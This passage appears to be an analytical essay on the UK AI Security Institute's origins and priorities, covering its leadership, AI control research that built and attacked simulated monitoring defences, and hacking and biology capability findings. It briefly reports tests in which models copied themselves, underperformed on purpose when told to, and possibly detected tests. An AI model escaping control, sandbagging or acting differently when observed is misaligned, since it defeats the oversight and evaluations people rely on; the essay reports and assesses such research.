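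The directors' backgrounds moved closer to national security in the same period. Transformer wrote that the appointment of Adam Beaumont from GCHQ as interim director in 2025 appeared to "cement" the Institute's security focus. But under Beaumont the Institute also studied subjects far from traditional intelligence work. In May 2026 The Star listed the manipulation of human behaviour among the Institute's main concerns, along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Institute's researchers were also investigating whether models detect tests and change their behaviour in response.

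The clearest influence of a single recruit, Geoffrey Irving, came after the mission had changed. Within days of his arrival in April 2024, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies were about to make at the Seoul summit. In *Reflections on AISI* he describes how the Institute then began research on AI control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. No developer had such defences at the time, so the researchers built simulated ones and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems of this kind.

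Irving acknowledges that experts disagree widely about whether AI systems could escape human control, and that the world needs work on both present and possible future dangers. A different chief scientist might reasonably have spent the money on other work. The Institute has given out more than £15 million in research grants, so its senior researchers' priorities probably affect work outside the government too.

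The Institute's main areas of work have outlasted the premierships of Sunak and his successor, Keir Starmer. Cavanaugh and Singer credit governments of both parties with building up Britain's expertise. This continuity is good evidence that the focus on catastrophic risk no longer needed Sunak's support, but poor evidence about who started it, because we would also expect continuity under the other three explanations. Leung and Irving stayed until 2026, the security agencies remained involved, and the labs kept offering access for much the same purposes. Labour ministers may also have looked at the evidence and agreed with their predecessors.

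In June 2026 President Trump imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which cut off British users for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence report in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the Institute lost access too. The loss could have shown how much the programme depends on the labs, but three weeks was too short to tell whether the Institute would have changed its research to suit the models it could still get.

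### Did later advances justify the early focus?

Sunak's supporters can point to AI's progress since then. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By the end of 2025 they completed half, and one model had finished tasks that normally require ten years of experience. In biology, the Institute asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing workable instructions than those who had only the internet.

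By spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would need about 20 hours. When Anthropic decided in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, the Institute published its own findings within six days. The government could not have done this if it had waited until 2026 to start hiring. Coleman and Lawrence, who want Britain to secure long-term access to advanced AI, now call the country's safety expertise its main source of leverage.

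These results support the decision to study misuse much more than the decision to study loss of control, where the evidence is mixed. Models succeeded in 5% of the Institute's self-copying tests in 2023 and 60% in 2025. Some could also deliberately underperform in a test when researchers told them to. But by December 2025 the Institute had found no evidence of models trying to do either spontaneously. People who fear losing control of AI would reply that testing is meant to find these abilities before a model uses them.

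The critics' main answer is that the early focus led governments to neglect other problems, even if the dangers were real. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that in 2023 existential risk often eclipsed the harms that AI companies were already causing, and that it drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing old ones. Models' improvement at hacking doesn't refute this argument, which is about what governments neglected in the meantime. In Britain, ministers had still not regulated facial recognition when the summit took place, and public bodies were already using software to look for welfare fraud.

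It is hard to say how much of that neglect the Taskforce caused. Ministers could have both funded safety tests and regulated facial recognition, since the two needed different experts and the tests needed no new law. The Taskforce's focus more directly displaced the public-service pilots that ministers had promised in April 2023, and nobody knows what those would have achieved.
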